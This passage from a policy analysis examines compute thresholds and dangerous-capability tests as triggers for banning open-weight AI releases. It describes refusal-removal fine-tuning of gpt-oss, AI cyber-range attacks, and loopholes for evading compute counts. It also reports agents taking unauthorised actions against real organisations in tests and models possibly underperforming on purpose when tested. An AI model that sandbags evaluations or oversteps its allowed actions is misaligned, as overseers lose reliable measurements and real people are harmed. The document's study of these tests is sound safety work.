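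DeepSeek-R1 also shows how strict MIRI's post-training limit is. The estimates for V3 and R1 differ by about 10²⁴ FLOP, which is roughly the compute used to turn V3 into R1. Both estimates are rounded, so the true amount could be much smaller, but it would have to be ten times smaller to meet the limit of 10²³ FLOP. So MIRI's rule would probably have prevented anyone from turning an old open model like V3 into a reasoning model by the same method at the same scale.

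MIRI's comparison predates the leading open models of 2026. Kimi K3, whose release intensified the argument about restrictions in the United States, very likely took more than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, which would put it above MIRI's cutoff. If the compute needed for a given capability fell threefold each year, matching DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025, would have taken about 8 × 10²³ FLOP by mid-2026, just under the cutoff. K3 was far more capable than R1 and came close to the best American systems of its time, so it should have needed more compute than that. This inference would be weaker if efficiency rose much faster than threefold a year, as MIRI suspects it has.

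K3's training compute was almost certainly below 10²⁷, which would be 250 times that of R1. Whether it exceeded 10²⁵ is much harder to infer from capability, and requires an estimate of the actual training run. If it did, training K3 would have been unlawful under a ceiling of 10²⁵, and its developer would have needed a licence under *A Narrow Path* or had to report it under Aguirre's plan. If it did not, only the two drafts with a cutoff of 10²⁴ would have affected it. Negotiators who want a cutoff that permits the current generation of open models but no larger ones would first need such estimates, and would be relying on developers who have an obvious interest in a low figure.

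### Setting the cutoff too high or too low

If the cutoff is too high, someone can lawfully train a dangerous model and perhaps publish it. If it is too low, the treaty forbids harmless models and people lose whatever good those would have done. (*Taking control* has these the wrong way round, warning that too low a threshold would let human-level AI emerge outside the international body and that too high a threshold would delay safe development. The context makes it clear that the two were swapped.)

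As with a decision on a single release, being too permissive is harder to correct than being too strict. If a cutoff proves too low, states can raise it. The harm is some delay, though delay can be serious in medical research, for example. Lowering a cutoff that proves too high does nothing about weights already published, so a drafter concerned with open release has good reason to err on the low side.

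How cautious the cutoff should be depends on the evidence about models near it, and the case for 10²⁴ FLOP over 10²⁵ is mixed. Models trained with several times 10²⁴ FLOP are already public, and MIRI itself does not consider them dangerous in the relevant sense. Banning new models at that scale would give up real benefits to avoid a risk that appears small with 2025 methods. The argument for the lower cutoff is that better methods will make the same compute more dangerous, but this argument is weaker if the limits on research succeed.

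A low cutoff is also harder to enforce. At rated speed, 100 H100s would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about four months. Reaching 10²⁵ in the same time would take 1,000 H100s, and reaching 10²⁷ would take 100,000. Koopmanschap and Barten find that satellites and other methods can mostly detect facilities of about 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody tries to hide them, but that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. A facility with 100 would fit in a 12-metre shipping container and have no distinctive cooling equipment outside. The 10,000 figure comes from a single open study, and intelligence agencies may do better. Still, it suggests that outside observation could help enforce a cutoff of 10²⁷ but would miss many violations at 10²⁴ or even 10²⁵.

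MIRI knows this but chose not to give it much weight. The draft relies mainly on tracing chips through sales records, inspections and informants, so that few clusters stay hidden. One commenter on MIRI's post thought enforceability should count for more. If 10²⁰ FLOP were enough for superintelligence, no treaty could enforce the necessary limit, because one H100 could perform that much computation in little more than a day. The commenter argued for a plan that doesn't require enforcing such a limit.

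The low cutoff could also make governments less willing to sign. Another commenter pointed out that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for systemic risk at 10²⁵ FLOP, and that a Californian law, SB 53, defines frontier models as those above 10²⁶. Those laws allow developers to exceed the threshold but impose extra duties on them, whereas MIRI would ban training at a tenth of the European figure and a hundredth of the Californian one. The commenter expected regulators to object that models of this size don't yet count as frontier models, but also suspected that the existing figures reflected political feasibility more than safety. MIRI partly agreed, and said it had focused on the safety analysis.

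Losing signatories would especially weaken a limit on open release, because if a company in a country outside the treaty publishes a large model, anyone can get it, including people in the countries that signed. A model kept private there would give the other countries only one more developer to worry about. A cutoff of 10²⁵ FLOP accepted by every country with a serious AI industry might therefore prevent more releases of dangerous models than a cutoff of 10²⁴ FLOP that one of them refused. The lower cutoff is better only if the countries whose companies publish the most capable open models, especially China, would accept it.

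## Counting the compute and knowing what the count misses

Two countries could agree to the same cutoff and still permit different models if they counted training compute differently. The biggest differences arise when one model learns from another, where two defensible methods can give totals that differ by a factor of eighty. Even a perfect count would miss abilities that come from better data, longer reasoning while the model runs, or tools that users add later.

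### The usual estimate

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, predicting what follows each token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters so that the next prediction improves takes about four more. So

FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include this formula for developers who need to know whether a model has crossed a threshold in the EU's AI Act. It applies to dense models, which use every parameter for every token. Many large open-weight models are mixtures of experts instead, which send each token through only a few of their many blocks, so only the active parameters belong in the formula. DeepSeek-V3 has 37 billion active parameters and learned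 from 14.8 trillion tokens, which gives

6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This agrees with the MIRI draft's rounded figure of 3 × 10²⁴. Mistakenly using V3's total of 671 billion parameters would give 6 × 10²⁵, eighteen times the correct figure. That would put V3 above a cutoff of 10²⁵ as well as one of 10²⁴, so a clause that prescribes the formula should specify active parameters.

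The same formula shows how much post-training a cap allows. Scher and colleagues would ban post-training above 10²³ FLOP. Dividing that by 6 × 37 billion gives about 450 billion tokens for V3, or 3% of the data in its initial training. This is far more than ordinary fine-tuning needs. Reinforcement learning uses up the allowance faster because the model has to write the answers it learns from, which takes about two operations per parameter per token. If it learns from everything it writes, the total rises from six operations per parameter per token to eight, and the cap allows about 340 billion tokens. If the developer keeps only a tenth of the answers, each token kept takes 26 operations per parameter, and the cap allows about 100 billion.

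A fixed cap is much looser for small models. An old open model with one billion parameters could be trained on about 17 trillion more tokens before reaching 10²³ FLOP, which is more than V3 saw in its initial training. This is probably acceptable to MIRI, which worries about models near the frontier, but the cap would be of little use to a drafter who worries about small specialised models.

Inspectors can also estimate compute from the hardware by multiplying the number of chips, the time they ran, their rated speed and the share of that speed they achieved. They can do this without seeing the model, but they often have to guess the share of rated speed. In one worked example, the European Commission takes a language model with one billion parameters and 370,000 hours of H100 time, assumes the chips ran at half their rated speed, and gets 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. For the first formula to give the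 same answer, the model would have needed over 100 trillion training tokens, three times as many as any other model in the examples. The chips probably ran well below half speed, or did other work as well.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Commission's research centre, suggests comparing the two methods to verify what developers declare. A treaty could require both estimates and make the developer explain any large difference.

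The Commission accepts estimates accurate to within 30%. That is reasonable when crossing the threshold only brings extra duties. Under a ban, however, a developer who reported 8 × 10²³ FLOP might have used 1.04 × 10²⁴ and broken the treaty. The ban should therefore apply to the top of the estimated range.

### What a clause has to settle

The MIRI draft and the Commission's guidelines are the most useful texts to compare because both do more than set a number. The guidelines, however, only determine who must document, test and secure a model.

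| Counting choice | Scher and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical precision | 16-bit equivalents or total operations, whichever is higher | Every operation counts equally |
| Post-training by the developer | A separate run with its own cap | Added to the model's total |
| Experiments | Large searches for good training settings count if they update parameters | Excluded if they contribute only lessons for the researchers |
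| Private synthetic data | Not mentioned in the definitions | Included, even for outputs thrown away |
| Public synthetic data | Not mentioned in the definitions | Excluded |
| Training of a teacher model | Not mentioned in the definitions | Excluded |
| Modification by someone else | Banned above 10²³ FLOP | Brings a developer's duties above a third of the original compute |

Precision matters because chips can do 8-bit arithmetic, which is less exact, about twice as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. If a clause counted only 16-bit equivalents, an 8-bit operation would presumably count as half. DeepSeek did most of V3's training in 8-bit arithmetic, so V3's total could fall to little more than 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP without any change to the model. MIRI's "whichever is higher" rule prevents this by counting each 8-bit operation in full. It also seems to count a 32-bit operation as two, though the draft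 gives no conversion rate. The Commission's simpler rule leaves less room for dispute and gives the same result for arithmetic at 16 bits or below, which covers most large training runs.

Deciding where one training run ends and the next begins is harder. Scher and colleagues define pre-training, the large initial run, and post-training as separate runs, so a new model could use up to 10²⁴ FLOP for the first and another 10²³ for the second. Their definitions don't require several post-training runs to be added together. A developer could propose ten runs of 9 × 10²² FLOP on the same model, totaling nine times the post-training cap. Inspectors would have to approve each run and could refuse. But runs below 10²² FLOP need no approval, and the owner of 16 H100s could complete one about every week. After a year the model would have had some 5 × 10²³ FLOP of post-training, five times the cap.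 An inspector might argue that fifty consecutive runs count as one, but the definitions provide no test for that. A cap on the cumulative post-training of each model, including any version derived from it, would be better.

The European Commission counts a model's training compute cumulatively. It treats a model as starting with its large pre-training run and including everything the developer later does to it, even after release. Someone who builds a new model from existing weights must include the compute that produced those weights. However, someone who modifies another developer's model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification is large. The Commission's indicative threshold is a third of the original model's training compute. It chose a fraction because a given modification takes more compute on a larger model, and it acknowledges that few modifications currently reach the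 threshold.

For V3, the Commission's one-third rule would set the limit at about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, eleven times what MIRI would allow. By MIRI's rounded estimates, turning V3 into the reasoning model R1 took about 10²⁴ FLOP, so an outsider could have made this considerable improvement and stayed just under the Commission's limit. A treaty meant to stop such upgrades should not adopt the one-third rule. The rule also seems to apply to each modification separately, so unrelated people could each add a little training to an open model, one after another, without any of them reaching the limit.

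In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) recommended leaving post-training compute out of the count. They argued that scaling laws relate capability to pre-training compute, and that fine-tuning usually took only about 1% as much compute as pre-training. The highest figure they knew of was 14%, apart from one small robotics model. Counting post-training compute would also mean measuring a model again each time someone adapted it. They accepted that post-training could improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would, but wanted regulators to allow for this when choosing the threshold.

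The argument about size is weaker than it used to be. If R1's post-training took anything like 10²⁴ FLOP, it was about 30% of V3's pre-training. A 2025 study by Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommends counting all compute that directly updates a deployed model's parameters unless a specific exclusion applies. The study interprets a law that already refers to "cumulative" compute, so Heim may not have changed his mind. The practical objection still holds for open weights, which thousands of people may adapt. A sensible clause would exempt individual small adaptations but require anyone who publishes a modified model to state the compute added so far, so that the next person can continue the count.

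### Teachers and students

Distillation trains a small model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The student is often much more capable than its own training compute would suggest. In a related method, one model writes synthetic data, such as worked solutions, and another trains on it. In both cases, some of the student's ability comes from compute used earlier to train the teacher.

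Suppose a company has DeepSeek-V3 write a trillion tokens of training text and keeps it private. At two operations per active parameter per token, this takes about 7.4 × 10²² FLOP. The company then trains a new seven-billion-parameter model on that text, which takes another 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. Under MIRI's definition, which covers only processes that optimise a model's parameters, the new model's total is probably 4.2 × 10²² FLOP. The Commission would also count the writing of the text, for a total of about 1.2 × 10²³. If a clause counted the training of V3 itself as well, the total would be 3.4 × 10²⁴, which is above MIRI's cutoff for new models.

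| What the clause includes | Student's total (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| The student's own training | 4.2 × 10²² |
| Also the writing of the lessons | 1.2 × 10²³ |
| Also the training of the teacher | 3.4 × 10²⁴ |

The highest figure best reflects where the student's ability came from, but a rule based on it would be unworkable. Every student of V3 would inherit the same 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, no matter how small it was or how little it learned. Almost any new model would also inherit some compute, because the internet now contains a great deal of AI-written text. The European Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. This exclusion creates a loophole, because the company in the example could publish its synthetic data and bring its count back down to 4.2 × 10²².

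The Commission's middle option is still the best of the three for counting compute. It includes the outputs a developer generates and discards, so if a teacher model writes 100 answers and the developer keeps the best 10, all 100 count. But it won't stop distillation from a very capable teacher, because generating the training data takes little compute compared with training the teacher. To stop that, a treaty needs a separate rule about who may train on the outputs of models above the cutoff. Scher and colleagues propose a partial one. Training runs above 10²² FLOP may use only methods on an approved list, and their definition of methods includes data generation, so the technical body could prohibit distillation in those runs by leaving it off the list. This rule also wouldn't cover a student model trained with less than 10²² FLOP.

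### Where compute and capability part

Sara Hooker made the best-known early case against compute thresholds in 2024. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes her as calling the relationship between compute and risk "highly uncertain and rapidly changing" and concluding that fixed thresholds were likely to fail. Part of her argument is that better data and methods raise algorithmic efficiency. These gains are gradual enough that a regulator could respond by revising the cutoff.

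Training counts miss compute spent at run time, which is a newer problem. A reasoning model can work through a question at length before it answers, or try many answers and select one. Ansari (2026) suggests in *Beyond Training* that a capability needing 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that reasons longer or samples repeatedly. If so, a model at MIRI's cutoff could match one trained with a hundred times as much compute. Ansari offers this as an illustration and cites no experiment for the hundredfold figure, so a drafter should not treat it as a fixed conversion between run-time and training compute.

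The substitution has limits. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that a model of GPT-4's level, given 100,000 times the usual run-time compute, might waste most of it because performance levels off. But AI companies were quickly raising the point at which this happens, largely through post-training that teaches models to use the extra time. The paper therefore suggests two cutoffs, such as 10²⁶ FLOP for models in general and 10²⁴ for those post-trained to benefit from heavy run-time use. This is practical, but reasoning models are now so common that the lower cutoff would apply to most of the models anyone wants to regulate.

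Tools also add capability after the compute has been counted. A modest model can become a much more capable agent when given a web browser, a memory and a program that lets it carry out long tasks step by step. The MIRI draft does little to address this, because its definition of frontier methods explicitly excludes those that do not change a model's parameters, such as prompting, and its list of restricted research concentrates on training and chips. Scher and colleagues recognise the problem with run-time compute. They worry that their plan relies too heavily on AI continuing to need large amounts of compute to improve, and cite reasoning models as an early sign that this may be changing.

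Ansari calls the claim that training compute determines capability "empirically false at the frontier." Strictly speaking, that is right, since other factors matter too, but it doesn't make the count useless, and Ansari still recommends it for choosing which models to examine. Erben and colleagues write, more carefully, that the correlation between pre-training compute and capability has weakened.

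### The first-filter defence

Heim and Koessler agree with much of the criticism and call compute a "very crude proxy" for risk. They defend it only as a first filter, and accuse Hooker of misrepresenting existing laws, which use compute mostly to trigger notification and testing. A first filter has to be easy to calculate and available early, and compute is both. They argue that compute is also hard to manipulate, because a developer who uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model, whereas a developer might lower a benchmark score without making the model much less capable. The main weakness in this argument is distillation, which lets a developer reduce the compute count while keeping much of the model's capability.

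The defence supports the treaties' lower thresholds better than their upper ones, which use the same crude measure to forbid the activity outright. Heim and Koessler think compute alone should generally not determine which restrictions finally apply to a model, though they allow precautionary measures if regulators can lift those that prove unnecessary. MIRI could call its training ban precautionary, but if nobody may train a model, nobody can test it to show that the ban was unnecessary.

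Erben and colleagues recommend using a compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models at a given time, not to track a particular level of capability. A fixed threshold soon covers too many models to do this. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that tens of models were likely to pass the AI Act's threshold within months.

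### Which gaps matter most for open weights

Better data and methods make both hosted and published models more capable. People can attach tools to either kind, but a host can see suspicious uses and block them, so tools make some difference. The differences between hosted and published models are larger for run-time compute, further training and distillation.

A company that hosts a model decides how long it may reason and how many attempts a customer can buy. Once the weights are public, users decide this for themselves. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) proposes measuring capability by a weighted sum of the logarithms of training and run-time compute. With *T* for training compute, *R* for the run-time compute spent on a task and *w* for the weight of run-time compute relative to training, a limit of this kind would be

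log *T* + *w* log *R* ≤ *K*.

The regulator can hold a company that hosts a model to a particular *R*, but for open weights it has to assume the largest *R* a dangerous user could afford, so the rule amounts to a lower cutoff on training. If *w* were one half and such a user could afford a hundred times the *R* a host would allow, the training cutoff for open release would have to be ten times lower. Nobody knows the right value of *w*, which surely varies between tasks, and the formula ignores the fact that performance levels off. Still, it gives another reason for a stricter threshold on open release.

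A small group with few chips could still use a lot of compute on a few problems, though it could not run thousands of agents for months as a large company might. V3 needs about 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to generate a token, so 16 H100s at their rated speed could generate some 130 billion tokens in a week. Real output would be far lower, because chips generating text are idle much of the time while data loads from memory. Even 1% of that total would allow 10,000 attempts at a problem, each more than 100,000 tokens long.

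Regulating run-time use directly would help little. Ansari reviewed twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict such use and found that the technology for fifteen was already in commercial use. But the ratings come from large commercial providers, and Ansari treats privately run open models as a gap in coverage.

Users of open weights can also make run-time gains permanent by letting a model attempt a problem many times and then training it on the successful answers. The Commission's method would count the compute for both the attempts and the training, if anyone reported them. MIRI's method might count only the training, and nobody would have to report anything if each run stayed below 10²² FLOP.

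Distillation is probably the most serious gap, because a company can use it and release the result lawfully, without hiding anything. Suppose a company still hosts a very large model that it trained before the treaty, and uses it to teach a student model trained from scratch with 5 × 10²³ FLOP. If inspectors approve the method, the company may publish the student, because its training compute is below even MIRI's cutoff. The compute count would be accurate, but the regulator could infer almost nothing from it about how much the student had learned from its teacher.

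## Using dangerous-capability evaluations as the trigger

A regulator has to test a student model to find out how much it has learned from its teacher. A treaty can let the result decide whether the developer may publish the weights. The hypothetical release clause given earlier does this by forbidding the release of a model that gives a non-expert substantial help towards a biological weapon. But the clause doesn't specify how much help is substantial, how to measure it or how hard the testers must try, so two honest inspectors could test the same model and disagree.

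### From a harm to a pass mark

A usable trigger starts from a specific harm, because testers can't measure something as vague as "serious misuse". The drafter then names the capability that would make the harm more likely, which should be one that people who want to cause the harm currently lack. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, includes such a definition. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, explain that a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats, beyond what they could get without it.

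Testers can't ask volunteers to make a weapon, so they have to use a stand-in, such as written questions, harmless laboratory work or a simulated computer network. The clause also has to specify how much effort testers put into drawing out a model's capabilities. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, has warned that estimates of a model's cyber risk should always be interpreted in light of the compute budget behind them, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns*. The exact version of the model matters too. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that in one of the institute's simulated attacks, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and a newer version in 6 of 10. A developer should therefore have to submit the same weights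 it intends to publish.

The pass mark depends on how many attempts the testers make. If a model fails all of *n* independent attempts, its true success rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as

1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

If a model fails all 12 attempts at a task, the 95% upper confidence bound on its success rate is 22%, and it takes 59 straight failures to bring that bound below 5%. Even 5% may be too high for published weights, because nobody can limit how often a user tries. With a success rate of *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* independent tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is 92% for a rate of 5% and 50 tries. Unlimited retries matter less where each failure might alert the victim.

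Finally, the clause needs a safety margin to allow for abilities the testers failed to elicit and for improvements that outsiders make later. The drafter can set the trigger at a lower score on the same test or use an easier test. The table shows how these choices might look for two harms, using illustrative numbers.

| Step | Biological example | Cyber example |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Many deaths from a known pathogen made by a non-expert | Long outages at hospitals or power companies after a break-in |
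| Capability | Getting novices through laboratory work they could not otherwise complete | Breaking into a well-defended network without human help |
| Test | Laboratory trial with a harmless virus, comparing novices with and without the model | Simulated company networks |
| Elicitation | Refusals trained away, web access, further training in biology, users who have practised with the model | Refusals trained away, hacking tools, further training in hacking, a stated compute budget per attempt |
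| Pass mark | Testers can rule out, at 95% confidence, that the model doubles the novices' success rate | No success in 59 attempts |
| Margin | Drafters consider a tripling dangerous but set the limit at a doubling | Drafters worry about well-defended networks but test on a weakly defended one |
| Tester and time | Independent body, before release | Independent body, before release |

### Testing the model an attacker would have

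In the earlier example of a release clause, testers left the hosted model's safeguards on but trained the refusals out of a copy before deciding whether to publish the model. A determined attacker would also train the model in the dangerous field, so testers have to do the same.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI point out that developers of recent open models had estimated possible harm by reporting how often the model refuses unsafe requests. This can be misleading because it describes only the released version. On a set of long written questions about creating biological threats, the released version of OpenAI's own gpt-oss-120B scored about zero because it always refused, but after further training it scored above the human expert baseline of roughly 20%.

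This result comes from OpenAI's study of the worst an attacker could do with gpt-oss, conducted before the company published the weights in August 2025. The researchers imagined an attacker who had technical skill, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but could not train an equally capable model from scratch. They then acted as this attacker, using OpenAI's own training methods.

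First they rewarded gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which cut refusals to nearly 0% without reducing its general capability. For biology, they trained it to search the web while reasoning and gave it questions from public and internal collections. They also had o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, insert errors into laboratory protocols, and trained gpt-oss to find them. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions, with hacking tools and a web browser that blocked sites containing the solutions.

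The biology training improved the model's performance, mainly by getting it to stop refusing and teaching it to use the browser. The retrained model beat o3, which OpenAI had rated below its High level, by one point on one of OpenAI's four biology benchmarks and did worse on the others. On separate tests by SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek-R1 with web browsing. It still did worse than human experts at finding errors in protocols.

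In cybersecurity, the extra training raised scores on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and neither gpt-oss nor o3 could break through any of the simulated networks without hints. Most failures came from managing time badly or abandoning promising approaches, and had little to do with hacking knowledge. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per puzzle to solve three quarters of the professional ones at least once. An attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but doing so on a live system would probably attract attention.

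OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) records that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the testing and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. OpenAI then published the weights.

A treaty could adopt much of this method, especially its practice of stating how strong an attacker the tester assumes. By MIRI's cost estimate, the cap on post-training in its draft would allow only about $100,000 of computing, so a tester who assumed that attackers obey the cap would prepare for a much weaker attacker than OpenAI did. Even OpenAI may have underestimated what attackers could do, because Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that their tools were simple, and that an attacker might gain more by restoring the hazardous material OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

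Treaty drafters should be more careful about copying OpenAI's standard of comparison. The company gave a lot of weight to marginal risk, meaning how much gpt-oss would add to what people could already do with other open models. It found that on most biology tests some other open model already scored about as well. Marginal risk is a reasonable test for one developer to use, but it makes a poor general rule because the limit rises with each release. If each new model could score up to five points above the best existing open model, the permitted score could rise by fifty points after ten releases without anyone breaking the rule. Wallace and colleagues warn of this themselves and recommend considering absolute risk as well, which in a treaty means setting a fixed maximum score.

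The study also covers only one model, gpt-oss, which is now more than a year old. Its reassuring result doesn't carry over to Kimi K3 and the other leading open models of 2026, which are much more capable. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued at a similar pace.

### The biological example

All but one of OpenAI's own biology benchmarks were harmless proxies. All of them tested what a model can write, but the harm depends on what a person can do in a laboratory with the model's help. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, which reports the largest public trial of its kind.

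The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly divided them into two groups. Both could use the internet, but only one could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks, and they had to find the right materials in an inventory that included irrelevant ones.

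The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing the virus. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 did so (5.2%), against 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without. The models seemed to help with parts of the work. People with AI succeeded more often at growing cells, 68.8% against 55.3%, a difference just short of statistical significance, and did so about six days sooner. They were also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers added an analysis that pooled all the tasks. It estimated an improvement of about 1.4 times on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

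By then the leading models were outscoring experts on biology benchmarks, so high scores evidently overstate how much a model helps a novice. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The models often gave incorrect DNA sequences, and 40% of the participants with AI never uploaded an image. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

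The trial does not show that a treaty can ignore these models. So few people finished that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The organisers also supplied the laboratory and materials, gave only four hours of training in using AI, and did not fine-tune the models for biology. Hong and colleagues warn against treating the result as a worst-case estimate.

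Because the result is uncertain, whether the mid-2025 models pass depends on how the clause is worded. They would pass if the clause blocked release only when a trial found a statistically significant improvement, and a developer could improve its chances under that rule by running a small trial. The clause in the table instead blocks release until testers can rule out a doubling. The same models would fail, because the 95% interval for the trial's main measure runs from 0.24 to 2.62 and so includes a doubling. The second rule is better for an irreversible decision because it gives the developer a reason to want a larger trial.

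Such a trial could be very large. If 6.6% of unaided novices succeed, a standard approximation suggests that testers would need about 600 people in each group to have a 90% chance of clearing a model that gives no help. For a task that a quarter of unaided novices complete, about 130 per group would be enough. An easier task would need fewer people, but once more than half of the unaided group succeed, no model can double the rate, so the limit no longer restricts any model.

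Nobody could run a trial like this for every new open model, but one could be run occasionally on a strong reference model, with the elicitation effort the clause requires. If the reference model passes, developers could release later models without a trial as long as they score no better than it on a broad set of benchmarks after the same fine-tuning. OpenAI used o3 in a similar way, as a model it had already judged to be below the danger level. This approach assumes that a model with lower scores is also less useful in the laboratory, which is likely but not certain.

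### The cyber example

Cyber tests are easier to make realistic, because the real attack also happens on a computer. Testers build a simulated network, called a cyber range, and leave the model to try to break into it. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete a range called The Last Ones, which simulates a small and weakly defended company network. The AI Security Institute then built harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, is an enterprise network whose designers had its security reviewed. According to the institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the network has no intentionally planted way in.

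On December 1 the institute published results for three OpenAI models. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the range, while GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra finished all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra finished 11 before an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

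The testers had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. Thesis9 therefore cautions that the result doesn't mean anyone can use the public version to break into a real company. This is fair for a hosted model, but switching off the safeguards doesn't make the test less relevant to published weights, because users can remove the safeguards themselves. The lack of defenders and the setup error do weaken the result. A treaty should require testers to repeat a faulty test and put the release on hold until they have.

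The most awkward finding for a drafter is that models went from never solving Zero Energy to always solving it in a single generation. A rule that allowed release until a model solved the range would have given no warning. The institute had expected the range to hold out "for a lot longer", according to *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (Shanklin, 2026).

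Long attacks may produce such jumps because every step has to work. The Last Ones has 32 steps. A model that completed each step 85% of the time and could not retry would finish the whole attack about once in 180 attempts. At 99% per step, it would succeed 72% of the time. Tests of single skills showed a smaller change. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, an outside evaluation, the average score for finding and exploiting software flaws rose from 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 100% for GPT-6 Astra, and the score for simulated network attacks rose from 94% to 100%. The evasion score hardly changed, from 51% to 52%, which may matter a good deal against a network with defenders.

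The margin should therefore come from an easier test, since a stricter pass mark on Zero Energy would hardly have helped. The clause in the table uses a weakly defended network like The Last Ones as the trigger. GPT-5.5 solved that range in 3 of 10 attempts, so an open model of the same ability would have triggered the ban well before any model could solve Zero Energy. The drawback is that defenders would lose open models that can't yet break into a well-defended network. Drafters who find this too restrictive could choose a range of intermediate difficulty, but they would be guessing how much warning it gives.

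They also have to specify the network. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets", whereas the same model solved Zero Energy every time. These results don't necessarily conflict, because the targets differed and the tools and budgets may have differed too. But if a clause referred only to "hardened targets", a developer could choose whichever test its model failed. OpenAI uses similar language for its highest cyber level, "Critical", which covers a model that can carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a broad goal. The company said it could not rule out that Astra had reached this level. A company can act on such a judgment, but a treaty ban needs a clearer boundary.

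Fixed tests also become less useful over time. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on the ExploitBench benchmark, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with software flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. The clause should require testers to keep some test ranges secret and replace them regularly.

### Who runs the test, and when

Developers have no agreed standard for testing open models before release. Özcan and colleagues observe that one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release, and that outsiders can't verify whether a developer follows its own safety policy. They note that Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without any public assessment against the company's own framework. Under a treaty, the developer should therefore supply the weights and technical help, but someone else should choose the tests and report the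 results.

The AI Security Institute has much of the necessary skill and tests models from leading developers with many of their restrictions removed, but it has no authority to approve or ban them (Eastern Eye). A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 would require the Secretary of Energy to set up a testing programme (Congress.wiki, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, 2025). The penalty for breaking the act would be at least $1 million a day (Legisletter, *S. 2938*). Either the institute or the US programme could carry out tests for a treaty, though other countries would presumably want their own inspectors present.

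Testing a model with its safeguards off is risky. In July 2026, AI agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in 10 of 122 cyber test runs at the institute. The institute had given the agents open internet access. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *UK AI Tests Trigger Real-World Cyber Actions* reports 19 such actions over four days. Testers need an isolated network, and for an unreleased model they also need security good enough to keep the weights from leaking. Models may also recognise that they are being tested and do worse on purpose. Fine-tuning that rewards success at the task should reduce this problem, but testers can't be sure of eliminating it.

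The test should take place after training ends and before anyone outside the developer receives the weights. MIRI objects that the dangerous model already exists by then. This is a strong objection to relying on tests alone to prevent superintelligence, but a much weaker one to using them to decide on open release, because a developer whose model fails can still keep the weights private if its security is good enough.

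### Testing instead of a ban

To enforce its condition on deployment, PauseAI calls for agreed standards and independent "red-teaming", in which testers behave like attackers. It expects the list of dangerous capabilities to change as AI improves, and warns that evaluations alone are not enough.

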